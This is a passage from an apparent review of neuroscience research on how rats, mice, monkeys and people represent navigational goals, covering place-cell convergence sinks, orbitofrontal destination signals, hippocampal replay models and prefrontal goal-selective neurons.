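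The experimenters drew an arrow at each point in a cell's place field to show the average direction the rat was facing when the cell fired there. For 142 of the cells (31%), these arrows formed a pattern organised around a single point, which Ormond and O'Keefe call a convergence sink. Some cells fired most when the rat faced the sink, others when the sink was to the rat's side or behind it. The sinks lay all over the maze and beyond it, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal. Averaged across cells, firing was highest when the rat faced the goal and fell steadily as it turned away.

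A rat could use this population's firing to choose a platform. Suppose the goal is due north and two platforms rise, one 30° from north and the other 90°. The population fires more when the rat faces the 30° platform, so the rat can choose that one.

Several controls support the idea that the sinks are linked to the goal. The experimenters regularly rotated and wiped the maze so that the rats could not follow a scent trail. When the same rats foraged for scattered food on the maze, only 13% of place cells had sinks, and these did not gather at the goal. Before a wrong choice, the cells fired less towards the goal. Preparation for a particular step cannot explain this difference, because it appeared while the rat was still waiting and did not know which platforms would rise. But the rats also spent more of that time looking away from the goal before mistakes, so inattention may explain it.

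It is hard to tell whether the population signal encodes the goal's location or value, because the rat's only goal is also where it expects food. Ormond and O'Keefe describe the pattern as showing how good each direction is for reaching the goal, which is close to an action value. Varying the amount of food at a fixed goal would help separate location from value. The sinks of individual cells are harder to explain by value, because many are far from any food.

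Place cells may also signal the direction of a goal through the timing of their firing. As a rat runs, activity sweeps from place cells with fields at or behind the animal to those with fields ahead of it, 6 to 12 times a second. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (2026) examines whether these sweeps only sample the paths ahead or point to places of interest regardless of the animal's heading. It concludes that they indicate the direction of the goal.

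### Holding a destination throughout a journey

The clearest evidence for a destination signal comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, which also represents expected flavours and their worth. Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, trained rats on a 2-metre track with ten identical water wells. The rats got water by going back and forth between two of the wells, and the pair changed after at least six correct choices in a row. The experimenters recorded from four rats and trained a decoder to identify the well where each run would end.

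Until about 0.7 seconds before a rat set off, the neurons' activity indicated the well where it was standing. The decoder could identify the rat's destination from about 1.1 seconds before it set off until the end of the run. It assigned significantly lower probabilities to wells that the rat ran past. Individual neurons' activity changed a great deal during each run, but the patterns for different destinations remained distinct.

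The track was almost dark, and the lights that announced a new pair of wells came on under all ten wells, so the rats could not see which well to run to. When a rat was about to go to the wrong well, the decoder identified that well as accurately as it identified correct destinations. The decoded signal therefore reflected the rat's choice rather than the location of the water.

To test whether the decoder was picking up running speed, Basu and colleagues grouped trials with similar speeds and shuffled the names of the wells within each group before training it. If the decoder had relied only on speed, it should have done just as well after the shuffling, but it did worse. The same test excluded acceleration, running direction and the length of the run. Excluding the length of the run also counts against discounted value as an explanation, because every well gave water and their discounted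 values would have differed mainly by how long the rat had to run.

The experimenters then disturbed the signal in three rats, using pulses of light to make orbitofrontal neurons fire abnormally for six seconds, either as the rat set off or as it began to lick. Pulses at the start of a run led to more mistakes on that run. The rats mostly recovered by the next trial, so they had not forgotten the task. Silencing the region with a drug that acted on modified neurons also led to more wrong choices.

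This is good evidence that a rat uses orbitofrontal activity at the start of a run to reach the right well. It doesn't quite show that the decoded pattern is a target the rat pursues, because the light disrupted the pattern without replacing it with another. A stronger test would be to impose the pattern for well 3 on a rat about to run to well 8 and see whether the rat stopped at well 3.

The hippocampus can also carry information about current goals without changing its map of space. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, nine rats ran between goals at the two ends of a similar track and one in the middle. The middle goal moved for the second of three blocks of trials and returned to its old place for the third. Of the CA1 neurons with clear spatial tuning, 59% kept stable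 fields throughout, but 40% of those fired at a different rate in the second block. For example, a cell might always fire at the same spot, but at 10 spikes a second when the middle goal was in one place and 14 when it was in the other.

The pattern of firing across neurons carried nearly independent information about the rat's position and its goal. A decoder for position had an average error of about 13 cm whether the researchers trained it on one block or on all three. Another measure of the population's activity separated the first block from the second about twice as strongly as from the third. A slow drift in the recordings would have separated the first block more strongly from the third, which came later. Silencing the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that links the medial prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus, weakened the goal information but left the spatial map intact.

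This signal is less specific than the one in the orbitofrontal cortex. It distinguishes blocks with different sets of goals, but the rat ran to three goals in each block, so knowing the block would not be enough to tell which goal it was heading for on a particular run.

### How quickly the signals follow a moved goal

| Signal | Animal | When the goal moved |
|---|---|---|
| Cells near rewards | Mouse | Shifted after one or two rewards at the new place |
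| Sequence relative to reward | Mouse | Shifted, often before licking and running changed |
| Goal direction | Bat | Most cells lost their old tuning, some abruptly and a few over 10 to 15 minutes |
| Convergence sinks | Rat | Gathered around the new goal after retraining, and moved closer with practice |
| Orbitofrontal destination | Rat | Switched before each run between two familiar wells |

The differences are partly due to the tasks. Ormond and O'Keefe had to teach their rats the new goal with a series of easy trials, and one rat needed several days to learn it. The sinks could hardly have moved to the new goal before the rat knew about it. The mice already knew both reward locations, and a single drop of water could show them which one was in use. Basu and colleagues left out the trials in which rats were learning a new pair of wells, so their results do not show how fast the destination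 signal adapts to an unfamiliar goal.

Slow learning by the rat cannot explain every delay, though. On the honeycomb maze, the place fields of cells with sinks moved only slightly towards the new goal, even though the sinks, which are the cells' directional signal, had reorganised around it.

The speed at which the cells shift also provides some evidence about value. Many of Sosa's reward-relative cells fired far from the reward, and the population often shifted before the mouse changed its behaviour. Simple temporal-difference learning could not easily produce such a fast shift, because it passes a new value back along the track only one position per lap. An animal that works out values from a model of the track could produce it.

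## Hippocampal replay and planned routes

The orbitofrontal signal that Basu and colleagues decoded indicates where a rat will end its run, but not how it will get there. To plan a route, an animal has to represent the places along the way before it reaches them. The best-known candidate for such a representation is replay, in which place cells fire in quick succession while the animal rests or sleeps, as if it were running through their place fields. Replay differs from the sweeps of activity that occur several times a second while a rat runs. *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2015) relates these sweeps to the animal's goal too.

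A replayed route to food could be a plan, or it could be a memory that the brain is strengthening for later use. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, raises a third possibility, that replay is an incidental result of how the neurons are already connected.

### Detecting a replay event

Replay usually coincides with a sharp-wave ripple, a brief burst of electrical waves in the hippocampus at 150 to 250 cycles a second. To find replay, researchers search recordings either for ripples or for moments when many place cells fire at once. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, used the second method in four rats, recording 103 to 250 neurons at a time. They selected moments when a rat was nearly still, the neurons' combined firing rose more than three standard deviations above its average, and at least 10%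 of the neurons took part.

They then estimated which position the firing represented in each 20-millisecond window. They had already measured how fast each cell fired at every place while the rat was running, so they could calculate how probable each place x was, given the spikes:

$$P(x \mid \text{spikes}) \propto \left(\prod_i f_i(x)^{n_i}\right) e^{-\tau \sum_i f_i(x)}$$

Here f_i(x) is the usual firing rate of cell i at place x, n_i is the number of times it fired in the window, and τ is the window's length. Suppose one cell fires 20 times a second at place A and twice a second at place B, and a second cell fires twice a second at A and 20 times a second at B. The exponential term is then the same for both places. If the first cell fires twice in a window and the second is silent, the odds of A over B are 20² to 2², or 400 to 4, so the probability of A is 99%.

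Moving the window five milliseconds at a time gave a series of positions. A series counted as a replayed path if it had at least ten steps, no jump of 20 cm or more, and at least 40 cm between its two ends. Depending on the session, 25% to 44% of the bursts qualified. These paths lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered up to two metres.

Random firing might also occasionally produce a smooth path. To see how often, Pfeiffer and Foster scrambled the data 5,000 times by swapping the cells' identities and another 5,000 times by moving their place fields, then applied the same criteria. An event's p-value is roughly the fraction of its scrambled versions that meet the criteria. None of the 2,028 events had a p-value above 0.02.

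How much replay researchers find depends heavily on their method. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, used a more flexible decoder and found continuous paths or positions in about 95% of ripples. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that some replay occurs without ripples, so searching only for ripples can miss it.

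### Sequences towards a remembered well

Pfeiffer and Foster's rats searched for chocolate milk in a two-metre square arena with 36 identical wells. The experimenters filled one well at a time, silently and out of sight. Every second reward was in a "home" well that stayed the same all day, and the others were in wells chosen at random. The rats took shorter routes to the home well than to the random ones, so they remembered where it was and could not sense which well was full. For the first 19 trials of each day, the random wells did not repeat, so every trip home had a new starting point.

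When a rat was away from the home well, its replayed paths ended there more often than at any other well. Time spent at the home well did not explain this, because replay did not favour places where the rat had spent longer. When the experimenters chose a new home well the next day, replay favoured the new one. When the rat was at the home well, replay showed little sign of the random well where it had just been drinking.

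The replayed paths also matched the rat's next movements. Pfeiffer and Foster drew circles of increasing size around the rat and measured the angle between the points where the replayed path and the rat's real path crossed each circle. When replay occurred away from home, the angles clustered around zero for the path the rat was about to take and were more spread out for the path it had just taken. This was also true in the first 19 trials, when the rat was about to make a new journey. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the replayed paths did not simply represent the ground in front of them.

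The rat could count on finding milk only at the home well, so that well was probably the most valuable place in the arena as well as the rat's usual destination. Replay's bias towards it could therefore reflect either its value or the rat's plan to go there. Before trips from a random well to somewhere other than home, the replayed paths again matched the coming route, and they represented the home well less strongly than before trips home. If replay reflected only the wells' long-run value, it should have represented the home well equally strongly in both cases.

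On the three-goal track described earlier, Golipour and colleagues found that brief hippocampal sequences in the three seconds before a run also differed depending on where the rat was about to go.

### Past goals and future choices

Replay sequences that resemble an animal's next path are not enough to show that the animal uses replay to plan. The content of the replay should also predict the animal's choice from one trial to the next and change when the goal changes, and altering the replay should alter the choice. Pfeiffer and Foster moved the home well only between days, and they did not interfere with replay.

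Gillespie and colleagues designed a task in which the goal changed often. Four rats worked in an eight-arm maze where only one arm at a time gave a large reward. On each trial, a rat had to hold its nose in a central port for 2 to 20 seconds before it could choose an arm, which gave it plenty of time for replay. After the rat had earned 4 to 15 rewards in the goal arm, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it.

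Before choosing an arm, the rats usually replayed the previous goal more than any other arm. While they were searching for a new goal, the previous one accounted for about 20% of replay of the arms, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. Only two of the four rats replayed the arm they were about to enter more than expected by chance, and only slightly. Even after the rats were reliably returning to the new goal, they replayed the old one more.

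Replay also did not predict mistakes. If rats chose an arm by replaying it, they should have replayed the current goal less often before wrong choices. Three rats showed no consistent difference, and the fourth replayed it more before errors. A statistical model based on how often rats replayed the past, future, current-goal and previous-goal arms could barely distinguish correct choices from errors. Replaying the previous goal did not make a rat more or less likely to visit it, either. The rats stopped favouring that arm within a few trials, but kept replaying it for at least two more changes of goal.

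Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to store memories of rewarded places and of places the animal has not visited recently. They suggest that Pfeiffer and Foster's rats may have replayed the home well because they had repeatedly received milk there. In Gillespie and colleagues' task, replay of the current goal became consistently more frequent only after a rat had received about five rewards there. Repeated reward would explain the bias towards the home well in Pfeiffer and Foster's rats, but not why replay matched their routes to other places.

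The difference between the tasks may also matter, because a rat in the eight-arm maze that remembers the right arm can walk straight into it, while a rat in the open arena has to find a path from a new starting point. The maze results are therefore strong evidence that replay doesn't choose the goal, but weaker evidence about whether it helps an animal plan a route to a goal it has already chosen.

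Researchers can also test whether replay follows an animal's current target by changing what the animal needs. In one experiment, four rats could choose between food in one arm of a T-shaped maze and water in the other. On some days they were hungry and on others thirsty. The rats usually chose whichever they lacked, but their replay shifted towards the opposite arm, so on hungry days they replayed the path to water more often. The shift was already present before the rats entered the maze that day.

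If replay signalled the rats' target, or the outcome they currently valued most, it should have shifted the other way. The strength of a rat's preference on one day did not predict the bias in its replay the next, as would be expected if a hungry rat were still replaying the water arm because it had visited that arm often when thirsty the day before. As with the salt lever, a change in bodily state had an effect before the rats had any new experience of the outcomes, but here replay shifted away from the outcome they pursued.

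A rat might still use replay to decide where not to go. Gillespie and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats replayed the path to a place where they had received a shock, then avoided it. However, *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports that in another maze with shocks, the vast majority of replay occurred at the main reward site between trials, and very little at the point where the rats chose an arm.

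Evidence from people more strongly supports a link between replay and choice. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After people learned the result of their choice, replay favoured paths they had visited less recently. The brain may therefore use replay for planning at one time and for memory at another. This difference in timing alone would not explain Gillespie's results, because her rats replayed old goals just before choosing.

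### Choosing what to replay

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that planning and memory are uses of the same process. In their theory, which *Exploring replay* explains, each replayed step updates the stored value of one action, as if the animal had just taken it. A sequence of such steps can carry news of a reward along a whole path. The best step to replay is the one that would most increase the animal's future reward, which depends on two quantities:

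$$\text{priority} = \text{gain} \times \text{need}$$

Gain is how much better the animal would do at a place because the update changed its behaviour there. Need is the number of times the animal expects to visit that place, with later visits discounted:

$$\text{gain}(s) = \sum_a \left[\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\right] Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)$$

$$\text{need}(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} P(S_{t+i} = s)$$

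Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of choosing each action before and after the update, and Q_new is the action's updated value.

Suppose a rat at a junction always takes the turn with the higher stored value, and the stored values are 0.5 for left and 0.2 for right. It then finds food that makes the right turn worth 0.8. Replaying that turn changes the rat's choice from left to right, so the gain is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the food had made the left turn worth 0.8, the gain would be zero, because the rat was going to turn left anyway.

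Suppose the rat is certain to reach the junction once, in two steps, and γ is 0.9. The need is 0.9² = 0.81 and the priority is 0.3 × 0.81 ≈ 0.24. Suppose the gain at another junction is larger, at 0.5, but the rat has only a 20% chance of reaching it in two steps and won't visit it at any other time. The need there is 0.2 × 0.81 ≈ 0.16 and the priority is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, so the rat should replay the first junction.

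The theory explains why replay can run in either direction. After an unexpected reward, gain is highest for the step that led to it. Once the animal has updated that step, the one before it becomes worth updating, so the sequence runs backwards. Before a journey, need is highest for the places just ahead, which favours a forward sequence. Under this theory, a larger reward should increase reverse replay. *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* found that on a familiar track, reverse replay at one end became about four times as frequent when rats received more reward there. In new environments, reverse replay no longer favoured the larger reward when the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the midbrain.

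Gillespie's results are harder for the theory to explain. Once a rat has stopped visiting an old goal, replaying it should rarely change the rat's behaviour, so the gain should be small. The need should also be small, because the rat seldom goes there. However, Mattar and Daw's model leaves out uncertainty, and a rat that expects the reward to move again might benefit from keeping its memory of old goals up to date. The theory also has a practical problem, because to calculate the gain an animal would have to know how an update would change its behaviour before making it. Mattar and Daw do not claim that the brain can do this directly.

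Other models reproduce features of replay without calculating its usefulness. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann, Cheng and Piray, 2023), replay depends on how strong an experience is, how similar it is to others, and a mechanism that discourages immediate repetition. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* proposes that the brain links rewarding events more strongly to their context, which makes memories of them more likely to return. This second model stores no values, so a bias in replay towards rewarded places does not show that the brain uses replay to calculate value.

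### A network that plans with imagined routes

Replay could also guide a choice directly, without first changing any stored value. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an artificial agent that works this way. The agent had 20 seconds to collect as many rewards as it could from a hidden location in a small maze. Each time it found the reward, it restarted from a random place and had to find its way back.

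At each step, the agent could either move or perform a rollout, an imagined sequence of up to eight moves. During a rollout, the network sampled moves from its policy and used a learned model of the maze to predict where they would lead. It then received the imagined moves as an extra input, along with a prediction of whether they had reached the goal. This changed the network's activity and therefore its next choice, but not its connection weights, which stayed fixed after training.

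A rollout took the agent 120 milliseconds and a real move took 400. Suppose a wrong turn wastes two moves, or 800 milliseconds. If a rollout cuts the chance of a wrong turn from 50% to 20%, it saves 240 milliseconds on average, twice the time it takes. If the chance of a wrong turn is only 10%, even a perfect rollout would save 80 milliseconds on average, so the agent should move without one.

The agent learned when to use rollouts instead of following a programmed rule. After training, it used them on about 30% of its steps, mostly when it was far from the goal or had just landed in a new place. The 94 people who played the same game also paused longest in those situations. Jensen and colleagues then reanalysed recordings from rats in a similar maze and found that the rats' replay closely resembled the agent's rollouts.

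The agent's predictions of the goal's location are separate from its estimate of value. At the start of each rollout, it takes the most likely location as its imagined goal and keeps that goal until the rollout ends.

The model shows that brief imagined sequences can improve choices enough to be worth the time they take. It is weaker evidence that rats use replay this way, because the researchers designed the sequences to resemble forward replay. In the model, imagining a successful route makes the agent more likely to take it. Gillespie and colleagues looked for a similar relationship in the eight-arm maze and did not find one.

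### Interrupting and changing replay

The conference report *The 9th annual computational and systems neuroscience (cosyne) meeting* describes an experiment in which Shantanu Jadhav and his colleagues tried to interrupt replay by briefly suppressing rats' hippocampal activity whenever a ripple occurred. The rats had trouble learning a task that required working memory, such as remembering where they had just been, but no detectable trouble with reference memory, which holds facts that stay the same from trial to trial.

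This suggests that activity during ripples matters for some kinds of memory, but it does not show what the rats used that activity for. Suppressing ripples removes replay of past paths, future paths and old goals together, so the rats might have failed because they could not plan their next move, or because they could not store or recall the last one. Some replay may also have survived, since it can occur without ripples.

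The effect also depends on the task. Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, found that disrupting rats' ripples did not stop them from learning changing reward locations. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can even take new routes to a familiar goal without the hippocampus. Taking a new route therefore does not prove that an animal planned it with replay, although the hippocampus may matter more when the goal changes every day, as Pfeiffer and Foster's home well did.

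A more precise experiment would change which place the hippocampus represents and leave other replay alone, and the technology for this now exists. *RealtimeDecoder* describes software that decodes a rat's hippocampal activity and responds within tens of milliseconds. In a demonstration, the researchers gave a rat milk according to which part of a two-arm maze its neurons represented. Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, used the same approach to study whether rats could produce activity representing a distant place without a cue or any need to go there. Because the rats did not have to act on the memory, the experiment did not test whether the activity guides choice.

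Rewarding such activity just before a choice would not be a clean test either. If a rat receives milk while its hippocampus represents arm 3, the rat may come to value arm 3 more and go there for that reason. A better experiment would give no reward for replay and, on randomly chosen trials, interrupt only the replay events that represent one arm. As a control, it would interrupt an equal number of other events.

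If rats use replay as Jensen's agent uses rollouts, interrupting replay of the current goal should change their choice on the same trial. If replay updates stored values, the effect should last into later trials and appear mainly when the rat has recently learned something that would change its choice. If replay only preserves memories, the next choice should be normal, but the rat should be worse at returning to that goal after a long absence.

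## Goal-selective neurons in the prefrontal cortex during multi-step tasks

A replayed path lasts about a tenth of a second, but an animal on a long journey has to hold on to its goal until it arrives. Researchers have looked for a longer-lasting goal signal in the prefrontal cortex, mostly in monkeys.

A single-step task cannot isolate a goal signal. If a monkey reaches for a square on the right to get juice, the goal and the movement are both to the right, so a neuron that fires beforehand could represent either. In a multi-step task, the monkey may have to move up first to reach a square on the right. The first stop is called a subgoal, or immediate goal, and the place where the monkey receives its reward is the final goal.

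### The cursor maze

Jun Tanji, Hajime Mushiake and their colleagues in Japan trained monkeys to move a cursor through a grid on a screen. *Increased Firing Irregularity as an Emergent Property of Neural-State Transition* (Sakamoto, Katori and colleagues, 2013) describes the task. The cursor appeared in the centre, then a red square marked the final goal for one second. The monkey had to wait about two seconds after the square disappeared. On some trials, the experimenters blocked one or two of the four paths halfway through the wait. After the wait, the cursor turned from green to yellow, and the monkey moved it one square at a time, usually reaching the goal in three moves. The monkey received a reward only at the final goal.

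The monkey moved the cursor by twisting its forearms. Each arm could twist in two directions, giving four movements, one for each cursor direction. The experimenters changed this pairing after every 48 trials.

The table shows how the firing of four kinds of neuron should respond to changes in the task while the monkey waits, assuming that every goal is three moves away.

| Change to the task | Final goal | Immediate goal | Hand movement | Expected reward |
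|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same final goal, but a blocked path forces a different first step | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Different final goal, same first step | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Same path, but different twists move the cursor | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| Same path and twists, larger reward | Same | Same | Same | Changes |

The maze task included the first three changes but not the last.

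### Final goals, immediate goals and movements

*Representation of Immediate and Final Behavioral Goals in the Monkey Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports two types of activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex during the wait. One reflected the square the monkey intended to reach first, the other reflected the final goal, and neither reflected the hand movements. *Functional roles of the prefrontal cortex in updating behavioral rules*, a grant report on the same research, adds that most neurons active before the go signal were related to the upcoming cursor directions, and only a few to the choice of hand movement.

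A neuron could also be responding to the sight of the red square rather than to the square as a goal. This is less likely for neurons that stayed active, because the square disappeared well before the monkey moved. Visual and goal signals also seem to be partly separate in the brain. In *Encoding of visual stimuli and behavioral goals in distinct anatomical areas*, Basile, Gerbella and colleagues (2025) recorded from the lower part of the lateral prefrontal cortex in two monkeys and found the two signals in different areas.

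Sakamoto and colleagues measured how the goal signals changed during the wait. They recorded 887 neurons in two monkeys and estimated, for each tenth of a second, how strongly a neuron's firing depended on the final goal (F) and on the immediate goal (I). They then compared the two:

$$\text{index} = \frac{I - F}{I + F}$$

If F is 3 and I is 1, the index is −0.5, so the neuron mainly reflects the final goal. If F then falls to 1 and I rises to 3, the index becomes 0.5. In 148 neurons (17%), the index changed from negative to positive in this way. One of them at first fired most when the final goal was at the top right, and later fired most when the monkey was about to move the cursor up. Another 259 neurons (29%) responded to the final goal but not the immediate one, and their selectivity stayed almost constant throughout the wait.

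The switch could be the moment the monkey works out its first step. However, the researchers chose the 148 neurons because they switched, so the average across those neurons was bound to show a switch. On trials with blocked paths, the monkey also could not be sure of its first step until the blocks appeared, so the immediate-goal signal had to come later.

The timing of individual spikes gives some independent support. Just before the switch, the neurons fired more irregularly than at the start of the trial, although their average rate was the same. After the switch, their firing became more regular again. In the researchers' simulations, a network also fired irregularly when it was about to move from one stable pattern of activity to another.

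### Several steps at once

In 2006, Mushiake and colleagues reported that prefrontal neurons also represented later moves. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron as preferring a particular cursor movement at a particular step, such as left on the third move. The groups of neurons for different steps were active together before the monkey moved. Activity in the primary motor cortex, however, mainly reflected the arm movements. Since signals for arm movements were detectable there during the task, their near absence from the prefrontal cortex is more convincing.

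Donnarumma and colleagues also recount an experiment in which monkeys saw two targets in sequence, then a cue to look at them in the same order or in reverse. The same pattern of prefrontal activity represented the first target seen on same-order trials and the second target seen on reverse trials, which in both cases was the target the monkey would look at first. The pattern therefore reflected the planned order of the movements rather than the order in which the monkey had seen the targets.

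Donnarumma and colleagues built a model of how the brain might find such a plan. It has a separate group of simulated neurons for each possible move at each step, so five moves (up, down, left, right and stay) and three steps make 15 groups. When the goal appears, moves that lead towards it become more probable and the others less so. The groups then influence one another until they settle on a path. If the goal is one square up and two to the left, the groups for "up first", "left second" and "left third" can end up active together. The first step usually settles before the others.

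This explains why the brain would represent all the steps at once. A blocked square near the goal can change which first move is best, and the brain can take that into account only if it represents the last step while choosing the first. The researchers chose some of the model's features to match the recordings, so its fit to them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Nobody has yet tested the model's new predictions.

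*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes a network whose stable activity patterns represent places at future times. One reviewer objected that the network receives inputs specifying where and when rewards will be available, so the inputs might already contain most of the plan and the network might only have learned to read it out.

Brain scans suggest that people also represent plans separately from the movements that carry them out. Alejandro, Ikink and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution*, found that activity in the upper inner part of the prefrontal cortex shifted during planning from representing what people had seen to representing the abstract context of the task. The abstract patterns linked the plan to its execution regardless of the visual and motor details.

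### Previous and future goals

An animal also has to distinguish where it is going from where it has just been. Hippocampal replay is a poor guide to where it is going, since the rats Gillespie and colleagues studied kept replaying old goals.

Aldo Genovesio, Peter Brasted and Steven Wise examined the distinction between previous and next goals in monkeys that had to use events from the previous trial to choose their next goal. *Encoding problem-solving strategies in prefrontal cortex* (Genovesio, Tsujimoto and Wise, 2008) also used this kind of task, in which a visual cue appears on each trial. The monkey should return to its previous goal if the cue is the same as last time and choose another if the cue has changed, so it needs to remember its previous goal. Only trials with a changed cue can separate the signals for the two goals, because on the other trials both goals are in the same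 place.

Bownds (2006), in *Future and previous goals represented by different neuronal population the prefrontal cortex*, summarises the finding that prefrontal neurons reflected either the previous goal or the future one, but rarely both. Genovesio and colleagues suggest that separate networks help the animal avoid mistaking a goal it has already reached for one it still has to reach. That mistake could send a monkey back to the same place repeatedly, and the opposite mistake could make it skip a goal.

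### Progress through a sequence in mice

El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, studied longer sequences in mice. The mice moved around a grid of nine platforms, four of which provided identical drops of water in a fixed order. After the fourth drop, water became available at the first platform again. Each new task changed the four platforms but kept this loop. With experience, mice often took the shortest path from the fourth platform back to the first on their first lap of a new task. They had not yet made that journey in the new task, so they must have already learned that the sequence was a loop.

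The team recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven mice and found that 74% responded to progress towards the next drop, measured as a fraction of the time between drops. A neuron that preferred the halfway point would fire after 4.5 seconds of a nine-second trip and after 7.5 seconds of a 15-second trip. Simple responses to speed, acceleration, elapsed time or distance did not explain this.

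Discounted value doesn't explain this firing well either. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 per second and we count only the next drop, worth 1. Halfway through a four-second trip, the drop is two seconds away, so the value is 0.81. Halfway through a 12-second trip, it is six seconds away, so the value is 0.53. A neuron that fires equally at both points is not following this value. Its firing doesn't specify a destination, though, because it occurs at the same stage of every trip, whichever platform the mouse is heading for.

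Some neurons also preferred one of the four trips in the loop. In a new task, only 24% kept the same preference, about as many as expected by chance. El-Gaby and colleagues explain the changes by linking each neuron to a particular step in the mouse's behaviour, such as collecting water at platform 1. For example, a neuron might fire one drop after the mouse collects water there. If platform 1 gives the first drop in one task and the third in another, the neuron fires at the second drop in the first task and at the fourth in the other. This rule predicted the right quarter of the loop in a new task for 39% of the neurons, which is better than the 25% expected by chance but leaves much of their behaviour unexplained.

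Because the mouse runs in a loop, a neuron that fires a fixed number of drops after a visit also fires a fixed number of drops before the next one, so it could be part of a memory of the last visit or a plan for the next. To distinguish these, the team used the laps on which mice varied their route. If a neuron linked to a place was more active than usual at its preferred point in the loop, the mouse was more likely to visit that place later, sometimes tens of seconds afterwards. This held after the team accounted for the mouse's choices on the previous ten laps. Activity at other points in the loop did not predict a visit.

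The mouse neurons differ from the monkey neurons recorded in the cursor maze, but species is only one possible reason. The monkey recordings came from the lateral prefrontal cortex and the mouse recordings from the medial frontal cortex, and researchers disagree about whether rodents have an equivalent of the lateral area. The tasks also differed, because monkeys planned a path to each new goal and received a reward only at the end, while mice repeated the same loop and received water at every stop. The mouse experiment therefore cannot separate a final goal from an unrewarded subgoal.

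### Missing goal signals in rats

If a rat always takes the same path to the same place, a neuron that responds to the path will seem to respond to the goal. Böhm and Lee (2020), in *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, prevented this by having rats remember one of several goals through a delay and distractions, then reach it from different starting points and by different routes. Although the current goal was the main thing the rats had to remember, Böhm and Lee found no memory of it across a broad population of prefrontal neurons, whether in the neurons' firing rates, the order and timing of their spikes, or the way their activity varied together.

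*New information triggers prospective codes to adapt for flexible navigation* reports a similar result in animals that had to change destination partway through a journey. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex mainly represented the animal's current position and represented the old and new goals equally until the animal approached the choice point.

Golipour and colleagues, by contrast, found a goal signal in the rat medial prefrontal cortex that persisted while the animals ran and rested, and returned when they went back to an earlier set of goals. But like the hippocampal signal from the same study, it identified a set of goals, whereas Böhm and Lee looked for a signal of the particular goal of each journey, so both results could be correct. The better evidence for a signal of a particular destination in rats comes from the orbitofrontal neurons that Basu and colleagues recorded.

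### Controls for expected reward

In the cursor maze, expected reward can't easily explain why a neuron fires for a goal at the top right but not for one at the bottom left. If both goals are three moves away and earn the same reward, they have the same value while the monkey waits.

An experiment that keeps rewards equal can't show whether a goal neuron also responds to reward. Leon and Shadlen (1999) varied the reward in a one-step task. Monkeys remembered where a target had appeared and later looked there for a large or small reward. Reward size changed the delay, length and peak speed of their eye movements by less than 3% each. Varying reward size similarly in the cursor maze might therefore change expected reward with little effect on movement.

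El-Gaby and colleagues used identical drops of water, so their experiment has the same gap. Evidence from other tasks suggests some division of labour between brain regions. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards* describes lateral prefrontal neurons that encoded a planned series of pushes, turns and pulls according to its type, such as repeating one action or alternating between two. Neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, encoded planned sequences according to how much the monkey valued them. These results come from different experiments, so they are not a double dissociation.

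The brain must also connect the two kinds of information, because an animal that has chosen the best option still has to work out how to get it. In *Contributions of Orbitofrontal and Lateral Prefrontal Cortices to Economic Choice*, Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2014) studied how choosing a juice leads to a plan of action, using a task that separated the juices on offer from the eye movements needed to get them.

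### From a decodable goal to one that steers behaviour

Even a signal that depends only on the goal might not guide the animal to it. In *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a PFC-Inspired Reservoir Model*, Nakamura and Katori (2026) illustrate this problem with a simulated network that performs a simplified version of the cursor task. The network receives a brief goal cue, waits, and then chooses a series of moves. They compare a version whose internal connections briefly change strength with recent use, as real synapses do, with one whose connections are fixed.

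A decoder could read the goal from the activity of both versions during the wait. But when the researchers added noise, the success rate fell from 75.8% to 49.5% in the version with fixed connections, and only from 91.8% to 89.2% in the other. Activity that identifies the goal during the wait may therefore fail to produce the right moves later.

To count as part of the goal that steers behaviour, a neuron's activity should stay the same when the route, hand movements or reward change but the destination does not. The goal signal should last until the animal arrives, even if different neurons carry it at different times. When the animal makes a mistake, the signal should match the place the animal is actually heading for. Prefrontal activity met a version of this last condition in monkeys performing learned sequences of movements, where it predicted the point in the sequence at which an error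 would occur, up to three movements ahead.

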